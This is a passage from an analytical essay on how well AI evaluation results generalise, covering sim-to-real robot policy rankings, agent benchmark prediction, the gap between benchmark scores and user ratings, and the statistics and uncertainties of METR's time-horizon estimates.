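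These figures can also rest on very little data. Each policy had 24 real trials on this task, so Octo-Base succeeded six times and Octo-Small twice, a difference that chance could easily produce. In simulation, each Octo policy had 72 trials, and Octo-Small succeeded seven times and Octo-Base six. Two more simulated successes for Octo-Base would have lowered the MMRV from 0.111 to 0.

A perfect score can be just as uninformative. On a block-stacking task, r was 1.000 and the MMRV was 0. Two of the three policies never succeeded in simulation or in the real trials, so their points coincided, and a straight line always fits two distinct points. The third policy succeeded in three of 24 real trials. Because real success rates ranged only from 0 to 12.5%, the MMRV could not have exceeded 0.125, however poor the simulator.

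### Six policies on a near-straight line

The main SIMPLER tests, which used six policies and a wheeled Google robot, are stronger evidence. On the task of picking up a soda can, with 75 real trials per policy, real success rates ran from 13% to 92%. Their correlation with simulated success rates was r = 0.976, or an R² of 0.95, which is close to the classifiers' figures. Converting both axes to the probit scale lowers R² to 0.93, so the rescaling that straightened the classifiers' results does not improve the fit here.

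Part of this strong fit comes from the choice of policies. Three of the six were versions of one policy, RT-1, saved at the beginning of training, at 15% of training and at the end. The earliest RT-1 version and Octo-Base scored lowest, and among the other four policies r falls to about 0.62. The top three policies ranked in exactly the reverse order in simulation, though their real scores were only five successes apart out of 75.

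The MMRV for this task is only 0.031, because swapping policies with such similar performance adds only a small penalty. This makes it a fairer summary than the rank correlation, but a low value does not mean the ranking is reliable for choosing among the three best policies.

With only six policies, the correlations are also uncertain. For moving one object near another, the measured r of 0.855 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. Even so, closed-loop simulation was clearly a better guide than the error on recorded actions. Across three tasks, r averaged about 0.92 for the simulator and 0.31 for the recorded error.

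### The same simulator with a correlation of 0.40

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators and found much lower figures, including for SIMPLER. It tested five vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Three came from the π family and two from the GR00T family. The researchers matched nine tabletop tasks between the simulators and a real robot arm, then varied the look of the scene, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, and the object to be handled. They ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real episodes.

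| Simulator | Average r | Average rank correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.030 |

The averages hide large differences between kinds of change. For VLA-Arena, r was 0.99 when the wording changed and 0.24 when the look of the scene changed.

Several differences between the studies could explain why SIMPLER fell from about 0.92 to 0.40. Li, Hsu and colleagues built their scenes to match the laboratories used for the real trials. They adjusted the simulated arm until replaying recorded actions moved it like the real one, used photographs of the real room as backgrounds and copied the textures of real objects. The later study used a different robot and changed the conditions in both settings. SIMPLER also covered only seven of the later study's nine tasks and none of its tests with new objects.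 All five policies were fully trained, with no half-trained version at the low end of the range.

A narrow range of skill cannot be the full explanation. SIMPLER's MMRV was 0.226 when the wording changed, so the simulator must have misordered at least one pair of policies whose real success rates differed by 23 points or more. Each real success rate came from about 45 episodes, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

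In SIMPLER, both GR00T policies ranked above π0 and π0-FAST under all three kinds of change, but on the real robot with altered wording, they ranked below both. SIMPLER seems to have suited the GR00T family better than the other, which would put each family on its own line. This is a guess, because the comparison includes only two GR00T policies and three from the other family.

Five policies are also too few to tell the simulators apart with much confidence. A simulator that ordered five policies at random would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Averaging over four kinds of change helps less than it might seem to, because the same five policies appear each time.

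The researchers also tested whether the same kinds of change harmed policies most in simulation and on the real robot. For each policy, they scaled the harm from 0 for the least harmful kind of change to 1 for the most harmful. On the real robot, new objects did the most harm, with an average of 1.0, followed by layout at 0.68, wording at 0.24 and appearance at 0.01. The order was the same in REALM. In VLA-Arena, layout did the most harm and new objects averaged only 0.30. The simulators that ranked policies better also reproduced these sensitivities better, but that trend is based on only three simulators.

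To address this, they briefly trained each policy on demonstrations from the simulator before testing it there. With REALM, this raised the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875 and halved the MMRV to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator reproduced the real sensitivities less well than with none, probably because the policies had started to memorize the simulated tasks. The extra training brought simulated results closer to real ones even though some policies scored lower in simulation afterward. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers compared amounts of training against the same real results that they used to measure the gain.

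### Which changes keep policies in order

The physical and visual changes in these studies had different effects. Li, Hsu and colleagues varied the simulated can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction over an eightfold range. Success rates moved by up to about 15 percentage points, but r stayed between 0.957 and 0.990 and the MMRV did not change. These changes appear to have affected all six policies similarly, which would bend or shift a line without scattering the dots around it.

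Visual changes were less regular. Besides the scenes matched to the real laboratory, Li, Hsu and colleagues tested the same policies in scenes that looked less like it, with varied backgrounds, lighting and table textures, and averaged the results.

| Task | r, matched scenes | r, varied scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can | 0.976 | 0.960 |
| Move one object near another | 0.855 | 0.887 |
| Open or close a drawer | 0.915 | 0.737 |
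| Put an apple in a drawer | 0.969 | 0.235 |

The varied scenes did no harm on the two simplest tasks but a lot of harm on the apple task. The RT-2-X policy accounts for much of that drop. It succeeded in 7% of the real trials and 21% of the varied simulated ones, while the policy that did best in the real trials succeeded in 41% of those and 10% of the varied simulated ones.

Policies also differed in how sensitive they were to appearance on the real robot. In simulation, Octo-Base had reacted strongly to the color of the robot's arm, so Li, Hsu and colleagues wrapped the real arm in gift paper. Octo-Base's success at picking up the can fell from 29.3% to 0, while RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%. Two policies are too few to tell whether the relation is a steep curve, with weak policies losing the most, or whether Octo-Base has a specific weakness that adds scatter.

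In the 2026 comparison, the researchers replaced a banana in REALM with five other objects, such as a carrot and a hot dog. This changed the policies' success rates but not their ranking. However, the researchers had first trained the policies on a few demonstrations with each object, so the objects were no longer entirely new.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports real trials of five policies, so their rankings under different kinds of change can be compared without a simulator. GR00T N1.7 ranked first when the look of the scene changed and fourth when the wording changed. The rank correlation between the policy rankings under those two changes is only 0.2. It is 0.9 between altered layout and altered wording, and it averages 0.65 over all six pairs of changes.

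That average is close to the 0.70 that REALM, the best simulator, reached before the extra training. So a real test with the wrong kind of change predicted the ranking of these policies about as well as a good simulator with the right kind. Noise explains some of the disagreement, because with 45 real episodes per score, two policies 10 points apart can easily swap ranks.

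## Language-model agents across benchmarks

The terms in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) fit language-model agents only loosely. Developers of the leading models rarely publish their training data, so testers can't check whether a task comes from the same source. Testers therefore use a familiar public benchmark as the ID test. The OOD test can be anything less familiar, such as hidden tasks, a different benchmark or real users' requests.

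### New agents on the same tasks

The mildest change in test conditions is to keep the same tasks and test new agents. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tested whether results on a few tasks can predict a new agent's score on a whole benchmark, because full runs are expensive. The median cost of a run on 50 software-repair tasks was $163. The data covered eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

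Ndzomga's preferred method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, since a task that everyone solves or everyone fails can't separate strong agents from weak ones. A regression fitted to earlier agents then predicts a new agent's score on the full benchmark from its results on those tasks. Ndzomga compared this filter with several other ways of choosing tasks, and the table gives the results for the best method on each benchmark.

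| New agents | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| One agent at a time, same scaffold as the earlier ones | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Agents submitted later | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Agents with a new scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best-performing method, which nobody can identify in advance. Averaged over all the methods, the results for a new scaffold are 0.87 and 0.50.

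Ranks can survive when scores do not because of how Ndzomga calculates R². With $E$ for the average squared error of the predictions and $V$ for the variance of the agents' real scores,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E}{V}.$$

R² here measures how far the scores fall from predictions made in advance, not from a line fitted afterward. Suppose five agents score 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and every prediction is 10 points too high. The predictions rank the agents correctly, so the rank correlation is 1, but R² is 0.5. If every prediction is 20 points too high, R² is −1. On Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, R² was negative for agents with a new scaffold, while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

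An error that is the same for every agent means the line has shifted without changing shape or gaining scatter. A tester could find its new position by running a few agents with the new scaffold on the full benchmark. Scaffolds can change scores substantially. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with industrial agents in which organizing the work differently raised the pass rate from 43.2% to 55.5%.

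New scaffolds are probably not the only reason R² fell, because it fell even further for a random fifth of the agents. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a fifth is eight agents or fewer. When a group that small has similar scores, $V$ is small and R² varies widely. The evidence on scaffolds is also uneven, because Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, had 101 agents with 23 scaffolds, while the other benchmarks had two scaffolds each. With a new scaffold, Ndzomga's filter had a rank correlation of 0.98 on Terminal-Bench and 0.90 on the software-repair tasks.

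The chosen tasks are part of the benchmark they predict, which raises the correlation. The filter kept 39 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. Even if agents' results on different tasks were unrelated, with equal variance, the score on those 39 would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{39/89} = 0.66$ with the full score. If the scores on two halves of a benchmark have equal variance and correlation $c$, each half has a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with the whole. A correlation of 0.92 with the whole therefore corresponds to about 0.69 between the halves, which is the fairer figure to compare with a correlation on new tasks.

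### Public scores and hidden tasks

A 2025 competition at the CODS data-science conference provides such a test. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) analyze it in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*. The agents handled requests about industrial equipment, such as listing the chiller faults that a given sensor can detect. Every team had to use the same model, Llama-3-70B. Teams changed the instructions the model follows to write a plan in the planning track, and the code that carries out the plan in the execution track.

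Teams could submit repeatedly and see their scores on 11 tasks, though not the tasks themselves. The organizers then ran each team's best submission on 11 other tasks. The rank correlation between scores on the two sets of tasks was 0.69 for planning (20 teams) and −0.13 for execution (13 teams).

Neither figure is precise. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95% interval of −0.64 to 0.45 for execution and treats that result as only suggestive. For planning, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.36 to 0.87. Many teams also tied on the public scores, which took only eight distinct values among the 20 planning teams and five among the 13 execution teams. Four teams shared the top planning score of 72.73%.

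Eleven tasks are too few to rank similar agents reliably. Each task counts for about 9 percentage points, and the score of an agent that solves about half of them has a standard error of about 15 points. In execution, the public leader fell from 72.73% to 45.45%, or three tasks, while two other teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64%, or two tasks.

Ndzomga's data help show how much of this to expect from chance. The average correlation between agents' results on two single tasks ranged from 0.03 on Online Mind2Web to 0.30 on Terminal-Bench. If $\rho_1$ is that average, the expected correlation between scores on two separate sets of $k$ similar tasks is

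$$\frac{k\,\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\,\rho_1}.$$

With 11 tasks in each set, this gives 0.25 for $\rho_1 = 0.03$, 0.55 for 0.10 and 0.83 for 0.30. So even without any shift, a public score based on 11 tasks could predict a hidden one poorly. With 50 tasks in each set, the value for $\rho_1 = 0.10$ would rise from 0.55 to 0.85.

The shift from public to hidden tasks in the competition was mild. One public task was to identify which faults in Chiller 6 its supply temperature could reveal, and the hidden version covered both temperature and power input sensors. Several other hidden tasks concerned the same machines as the public ones. The teams may also have differed too little to rank, since they shared a model and about 88% of the execution code the researchers examined fell into four variants of catching bad outputs and redirecting them. The execution result is therefore weak evidence that agents fail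 to generalize, and stronger evidence that this public score measured little.

Repeated attempts probably inflated the public scores as well. A team's best score out of many attempts partly reflects luck, which doesn't carry over to new tasks. One team had made 31 planning submissions. On the hidden tasks, the average planning score fell by 11.3 points, while the average execution score fell by only 1.4 points.

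### From one agent benchmark to another

The public and hidden versions of one competition have much in common, so correlations between benchmarks with different kinds of tasks are a harder test of whether one score carries over to another. According to *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Bandel and colleagues (2026) found rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 across six varied benchmarks in their Exgentic study. They concluded that current agent designs are optimized for particular kinds of tasks and do not generalize robustly.

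A simple model helps interpret that range. Suppose agent $i$'s score on benchmark $b$ is

$$y_{ib} = \mu_b + g_i + s_{ib}.$$

Here $\mu_b$ is how easy the benchmark is, $g_i$ is the agent's general ability, and $s_{ib}$ is how much better or worse the agent does on this benchmark than its general ability would suggest. If the $s$ terms are independent and vary by the same amount on both benchmarks, the correlation between two benchmarks is

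$$r = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_s^2},$$

where $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_s$ are the standard deviations of $g$ and $s$ across agents. Treating the rank correlations as ordinary ones, 0.85 means that $\sigma_s$ is about 0.4 times $\sigma_g$, and 0.32 means that it is about 1.5 times $\sigma_g$. In the first case general ability accounts for most of the differences between agents, and in the second it accounts for less than a third.

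Under the same model, the correlation depends on which agents a tester includes. If $\sigma_g$ is 10 points and $\sigma_s$ is 7, the correlation is 0.67. Among agents of more similar ability, with a $\sigma_g$ of 5 points, it falls to 0.34. Li and colleagues' results on business tasks fit this pattern, since the correlation almost vanished among the best models.

In the CODS competition, the rank correlation between teams' best public scores in planning and execution was 0.41. With so few teams, this isn't clearly different from zero, and both scores are noisy because they come from an 11-task test.

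A large drop between benchmarks doesn't imply a low correlation. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports that prognostics agents, which estimate when machines will fail, had a pass rate of 84.1% on bearings and 42.7% on motors. If every system lost about half of its successes, the ranking would stay the same. The drop for a single system can be used to estimate the difference in difficulty ($\mu_b$ in the model) but not the scatter.

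### Static questions and agent tasks

A static benchmark consists of questions that a model answers in a single response, such as exam questions or short programming exercises. Static benchmarks are much cheaper to run than agent tasks, so developers would like to use them to predict how well a model will work as an agent.

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, found that standard static scores poorly predicted agent scores. They compared the static scores of the base versions of up to a dozen models, which have had only the initial training on large amounts of text, with the agent scores of the finished versions. Six models that scored between 86% and 88% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software-repair tasks. Across five static and four agent benchmarks, the correlations were mostly weak and negative.

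Much of this could arise because the models have similar static exam scores. Suppose the true correlation is 0.9 among models whose exam scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the relation is the same everywhere, the correlation falls to about 0.38 among models with a standard deviation of 2 points. The sample is also small. With 12 models and a true correlation of 0.2, the measured value could easily fall anywhere from −0.4 to 0.7. The negative correlations aren't independent evidence either, because the same models appear in every comparison. Developers also differ in the additional training they use to turn a base model into a finished one, and no test of the base model can measure the effect of that training.

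Qin and colleagues then wrote their own questions from records of successful agent runs. For example, a model might be given the task and the first steps of a run and have to choose the best next step. The base models' scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with the finished models' results on SWE-bench Verified. This comparison used fewer models because some base versions weren't public, so part of the improvement may come from the change of sample. Some questions also came from software-repair tasks in the same family as SWE-bench Verified, which makes them closer to that benchmark than a general exam is.

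In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) selected existing static questions by how well they predict agent scores. From nearly 60,000 questions in 19 benchmarks, they chose 100 for each of four agent benchmarks. They picked questions on which the better agents tended to do better, and questions that best captured the overall differences between models. To test the method on a model, they used only the other 13 models to choose the questions and fit a regression, then predicted the left-out model's agent score.

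| Agent benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions that need web search) | 5.8 points | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (repair tasks with images) | 2.2 points | 0.89 |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 5.1 points | 0.89 |

The average rank correlation was 0.81. SWE-bench Verified had both the smallest error and the lowest rank correlation, the reverse of the pattern in Ndzomga's data. When models have similar scores, it is easy to get small errors and still rank the models incorrectly.

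Leaving one model out is important here because 13 models are very few for choosing among 60,000 questions. If a question had nothing to do with agent tasks, the models' results on it would still have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more, positive or negative, with their agent scores about 1% of the time. That could be up to 600 questions, six times the number selected. Many of the questions that Song and colleagues chose do not resemble the target tasks. SWE-bench Verified involves only text, but 65 of the 100 questions chosen to predict its scores tested image understanding. These questions seem to work as markers of strong models, and such markers can fail when a new developer trains a model differently. Song and colleagues note that errors may grow for models unlike those used to fit the method.

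Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of that kind in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*. They gave 15 models tasks from the banking part of τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and must follow the bank's rules. They predicted the results from seven static scores, covering skills such as reasoning, knowledge and finding information in long texts. To test the prediction for a model, they fitted the predictor without any of the models from the same developer.

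The rank correlation between predicted and actual task scores was 0.42. The average error was 6.9 points, compared with 8.5 for a method that always guessed the average of the other models. When Guo and colleagues added scores for the agent's behavior, such as how well it kept track of the situation, chose actions and recovered from errors, the rank correlation rose to 0.78 and the error fell to 4.6 points. The behavior scores came from the same runs as the task scores, so they help explain the results but could not have been used to predict them in advance.

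| Study | Predictor | Left out of the fitting | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Whole static benchmarks, base models | Nothing fitted | Weak, mostly negative |
| Song and colleagues | 100 chosen questions | One model | 0.81 (rank) |
| Guo and colleagues | Seven fixed static scores | One model family | 0.42 (rank) |

Song and colleagues probably got a better result than Qin and colleagues partly because they chose questions for the purpose and tested the same version of each model on both sides. The gap between 0.81 and 0.42 could also come from the type of agent task or the treatment of related models. Eleven of the 14 models in the *PACE* test had a relative from the same developer among the models used for fitting. Some of the gap could also be noise, since the 95% interval for a rank correlation of 0.42 with 15 models runs from about −0.1 to 0.8.

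The results of Guo and colleagues suggest that a model's family affects how well its static scores predict its behavior. When they predicted an overall behavior score from the static scores, all three Claude models scored 5.5 to 8.0 points higher than predicted. A method that used data from other Claude models could have corrected for the family's advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest predicted score of the 15 models and the second-lowest actual one. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores is only about 0.17, or 0.38 without Gemini 3.1 Pro.

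Guo and colleagues split the tasks into separate groups and repeated the analysis in each. The ranking of these gaps stayed stable, so they are not just noise, and more test episodes would not remove this scatter.

### Benchmarks and users

The largest change in test conditions is from a benchmark to ordinary use. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, collected ratings from people using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own work. The study covered 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users, who could rate the agent from one to five stars each time it finished a piece of work. The researchers randomly assigned one of two models to each new conversation and kept the rest of the agent the same.

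Chen and colleagues then sorted the sessions into seven types of task, such as writing tests or fixing bugs, and matched each type with a benchmark. For two pairs of models, they calculated how much better one model did than the other on each type of task, both on the benchmark and in users' ratings. Each data point is therefore a type of task, not an agent as on the return plot. A high correlation means that users' ratings improve most on the types of task where benchmark scores improve most.

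The correlation was 0.66 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet against Claude Sonnet 4. For Claude Sonnet 4 against GPT-5, the paper reports −0.11 in its text and −0.18 in its table. Recalculating from the differences printed in the table gives about 0.63 for the first pair and 0.30 for the second, so the second correlation may not be negative.

Seven points are too few to support a strong conclusion, and the ratings are noisy. Some task types had as few as 35 ratings. If ratings vary by about 1.2 stars, as the paper's prediction errors suggest, the difference between two models on such a task type has a standard error of at least 7%. Several measured differences are smaller than that.

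The overall preferences are better evidence of a mismatch with the benchmarks. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users rated it 7.8% lower. On writing code from scratch, GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark but was rated 17.9% lower. Users sent 32% fewer messages in sessions with GPT-5, which may mean they gave up sooner. In the other comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 had the higher rating on all seven types of task but the higher benchmark score on four.

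A rating also measures something different from a benchmark score. The benchmarks test whether an agent can finish a well-specified task alone, while the median user in this study sent ten messages in a session. An agent that solves more benchmark tasks but misunderstands its user could get lower ratings. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, and raters tended to send more messages.

### One general ability or many specific ones

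These correlations could mean that agents differ mainly in a single general ability, so an agent that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. They could also mean that developers tune agents to particular tasks and scaffolds, so a high score on one benchmark is mostly evidence about similar tasks. In the simple model above, $\sigma_g$ is larger than $\sigma_s$ in the first case and smaller in the second.

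If agents' scores depend mostly on general ability, correlations should be high even between very different tests, as long as the tests are long and the agents vary widely in skill. Any low correlations should come from noise or a narrow range of scores, and should rise with more testing. If scores depend mostly on tuning, correlations should fall as tests become less alike, and each agent should have strengths and weaknesses that persist however long the test is.

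Ndzomga's stable rankings fit the general-ability view, although they look more stable than they are because the predicting tasks overlap with the full benchmark. The *PACE* results also fit this view, because image questions would be unlikely to predict software repair unless some general ability linked the two. But a general ability shared within a group of related models would produce the same result, so *PACE* is weaker evidence about models from new developers.

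The persistent gaps that Guo and colleagues found are the clearest evidence against a single general ability. The low end of the Exgentic range is further evidence, unless noise or a narrow range of agents explains it. The CODS execution tests were so short that their near-zero correlation is unsurprising whether or not such an ability exists.

The gaps Guo and colleagues found do not prove that developers tuned the models to banking tasks. The Claude models may be better at acting over many steps than their static scores suggest, in which case their advantage would carry over to other agent benchmarks. Qin and colleagues found some support for this in a few models, such as GLM-4.5, that did well on agent benchmarks as different as software repair and customer service. Static scores did not predict which models would do this. That would mean models have at least two general abilities, one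 for answering questions and one for acting, as well as more specific strengths.

On this account, results on one agent benchmark should predict results on another better than static questions do, though neither relation should be as tight as the one for classifiers. The available figures fit this only roughly. The Exgentic correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 overlap with the static results of 0.42 and 0.81, and no two of these studies used the same agents.

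## Forecasting what an agent will do

A company that plans to let an agent handle refund requests may want to forecast the agent's average success rate, whether it will do better than a rival agent, how often it will refund the wrong customer, or the most damaging thing it will do in a million conversations. A line relating scores in familiar and new conditions helps a lot with some of these forecasts and hardly at all with others.

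### Four targets

The line predicts the average score directly, and the scatter around it determines how precise the prediction is. If agents typically fall 0.2 above or below the line on the probit scale, a new agent with a predicted success rate of 50% will usually score between 42% and 58%.

The line can be less accurate for ranking agents than for predicting their scores, because an error that affects every agent equally leaves the order unchanged, as with Ndzomga's agents in new scaffolds. Errors that differ between agents can still change the order. With typical misses of 0.2, independent between agents, two agents whose predicted scores are 0.2 apart finish in the predicted order about 76% of the time, rising to 96% if the predictions are 0.5 apart.

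A line fitted to success rates doesn't predict how often an agent will take a particular action. Two refund agents may both fail on 10% of requests, one because it gives up and passes the customer to a person, the other because it guesses which account to credit. A tester could plot the rate of wrong refunds in both settings and fit a separate line, but that works only if wrong refunds are common enough to measure. An agent that made none in the familiar test can't be plotted on a probit axis, because the probit of zero is minus infinity.

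The worst act in a large deployment depends on the number of episodes as well as on the agent. An act with a 1 in 100,000 chance per episode has a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 test episodes, but it is almost certain to occur in a million. It has practically no effect on the average score, so no line fitted to average scores can predict it.

### What each method needs

To extrapolate a fitted line, testers need agents that they have already run in both settings, and the new agent has to resemble them. New agents are often better than all the earlier ones, which puts them at the edge of the plot or beyond it. With ten earlier agents, the standard error of a prediction is about 5% larger than the scatter around the line for an agent with an average score, and 45% larger for one that scores three standard deviations above the average. These figures assume that the relation stays straight.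 If it bends at scores above the earlier agents' range, the error can be much larger.

Testers can also use the rates of error, recovery and failure in the recovery model to forecast success on episodes longer than any they have run. But they need all three rates in the new conditions, and they may see too few failures to measure that rate well. A tester who has seen 25 fatal errors knows their rate to within about 20%. A forecast of 61% success then has a range of roughly 55% to 67%, even if the model is exactly right. The forecast can also be wrong if agents repeat the same mistake, because the model treats errors as independent.

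A proxy measurement that is easier to run, taken under the same shift, can replace most of the full test, as the encoder's prediction errors did for Träuble and colleagues' robot finger. Using a proxy requires some labeled data from the new conditions and a good guess about which part of the agent the shift will affect. The proxy fails when the agent's own actions lead to states missing from the proxy data, as probably happened with Clark and colleagues' environment models.

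Running the agent in a copy of the target setting avoids most of these assumptions, because the agent meets the states that its own actions produce. For a language-model agent, the copy might be a set of imitation websites and accounts. The accuracy of the forecast depends on how well the copy matches the target setting, and a simulator that ranked robot policies well in one study did poorly in another. People are harder to imitate than websites, and an agent may notice that it is in a copy.

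All of these methods require an existing agent. To forecast agents that nobody has built yet, researchers extrapolate a trend over time or over the computing power used in training.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, whose data Ord and Hamilton analyzed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the time a task takes a human expert strongly predicts whether an AI agent will succeed at it, and used this to express an agent's ability as a length of time.

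METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each agent six times per task and fits a logistic curve. If $t$ is the time the task takes people and $p$ the agent's chance of success,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t,$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the agent's ability and $\beta$ sets how much each doubling of task length hurts. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which $p$ is one half, which is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. For the 80% horizon, $\alpha - \log 4$ replaces $\alpha$.

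Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and $\beta = 0.6$. The curve gives it a 65% chance of succeeding on one-hour tasks and a 35% chance on four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

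### The latest figures and their intervals

METR's original series of estimates ended in May 2026 with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours, and METR warns that its measurements above that length are unreliable.

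A few months earlier, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that this estimate soon made look too low. In mid-January, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15. METR published the 12-hour estimate about five weeks later. However, the bottom of its interval is barely above the earlier model's five hours, so the data did not rule out a much smaller improvement.

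The choice of tasks and the choice of curve both add uncertainty that affects many models at once. In a March note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that the limited sample of tasks can move a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The logistic curve is also very sensitive to how agents do on very easy tasks. A steep curve gives an able agent almost no chance of failing a one-minute task, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which would turn 16 hours into about 10. They also raise the 80% horizons of those models by up to 100%.

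Changing the task set moved some estimates even more. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time, the time it takes the best horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same number shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope.

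The doubling time depends more on the tasks. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days when it used a larger set of tasks. Over a year, that is the difference between a tenfold and a seventeenfold increase.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the formula's straight line, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced it with a flexible curve shared by 26 AI models and predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so improving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has evenly spaced units. If so, whether progress looks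 exponential depends partly on the choice of axis, as the shape of a return plot does.

### Extending the trend to other tasks

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. The logistic fit gives no information about other kinds of work. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields but different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

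If horizons in two fields double at the same rate, plotting each model's horizon in one field against its horizon in the other on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope 1. Researchers could then measure a few models in the new field, find the line's offset, and forecast the other models' horizons. This line would closely resemble the one for classifiers, with kinds of work in place of image collections.

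There is evidence that the slopes differ. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that require judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

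*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data on work inside AI companies. Extrapolating the trend to September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when both figures are for the same models.

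Naam converted the 26.7 hours from Epoch AI's index of general capability; METR did not measure it directly. Some internal tasks may also be impossible for reasons other than length, such as missing information, which would shorten the 80% horizon. With $\beta = 0.6$, an agent that is bound to fail 15% of tasks has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which makes its 80% horizon five times shorter. If 19% of tasks are impossible, the horizon is 32 times shorter, and above 20% it does not exist. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap, but a user of the agent would still experience those failures.

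Extrapolation over time also assumes that the pace of progress stays the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz summarizes METR's estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) as progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

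If that speed-up applied to horizons that had been doubling every four months, they would grow 64-fold in a year instead of eightfold, with an interval of 15-fold to 512-fold.

### Forecasting behavior from safety benchmarks

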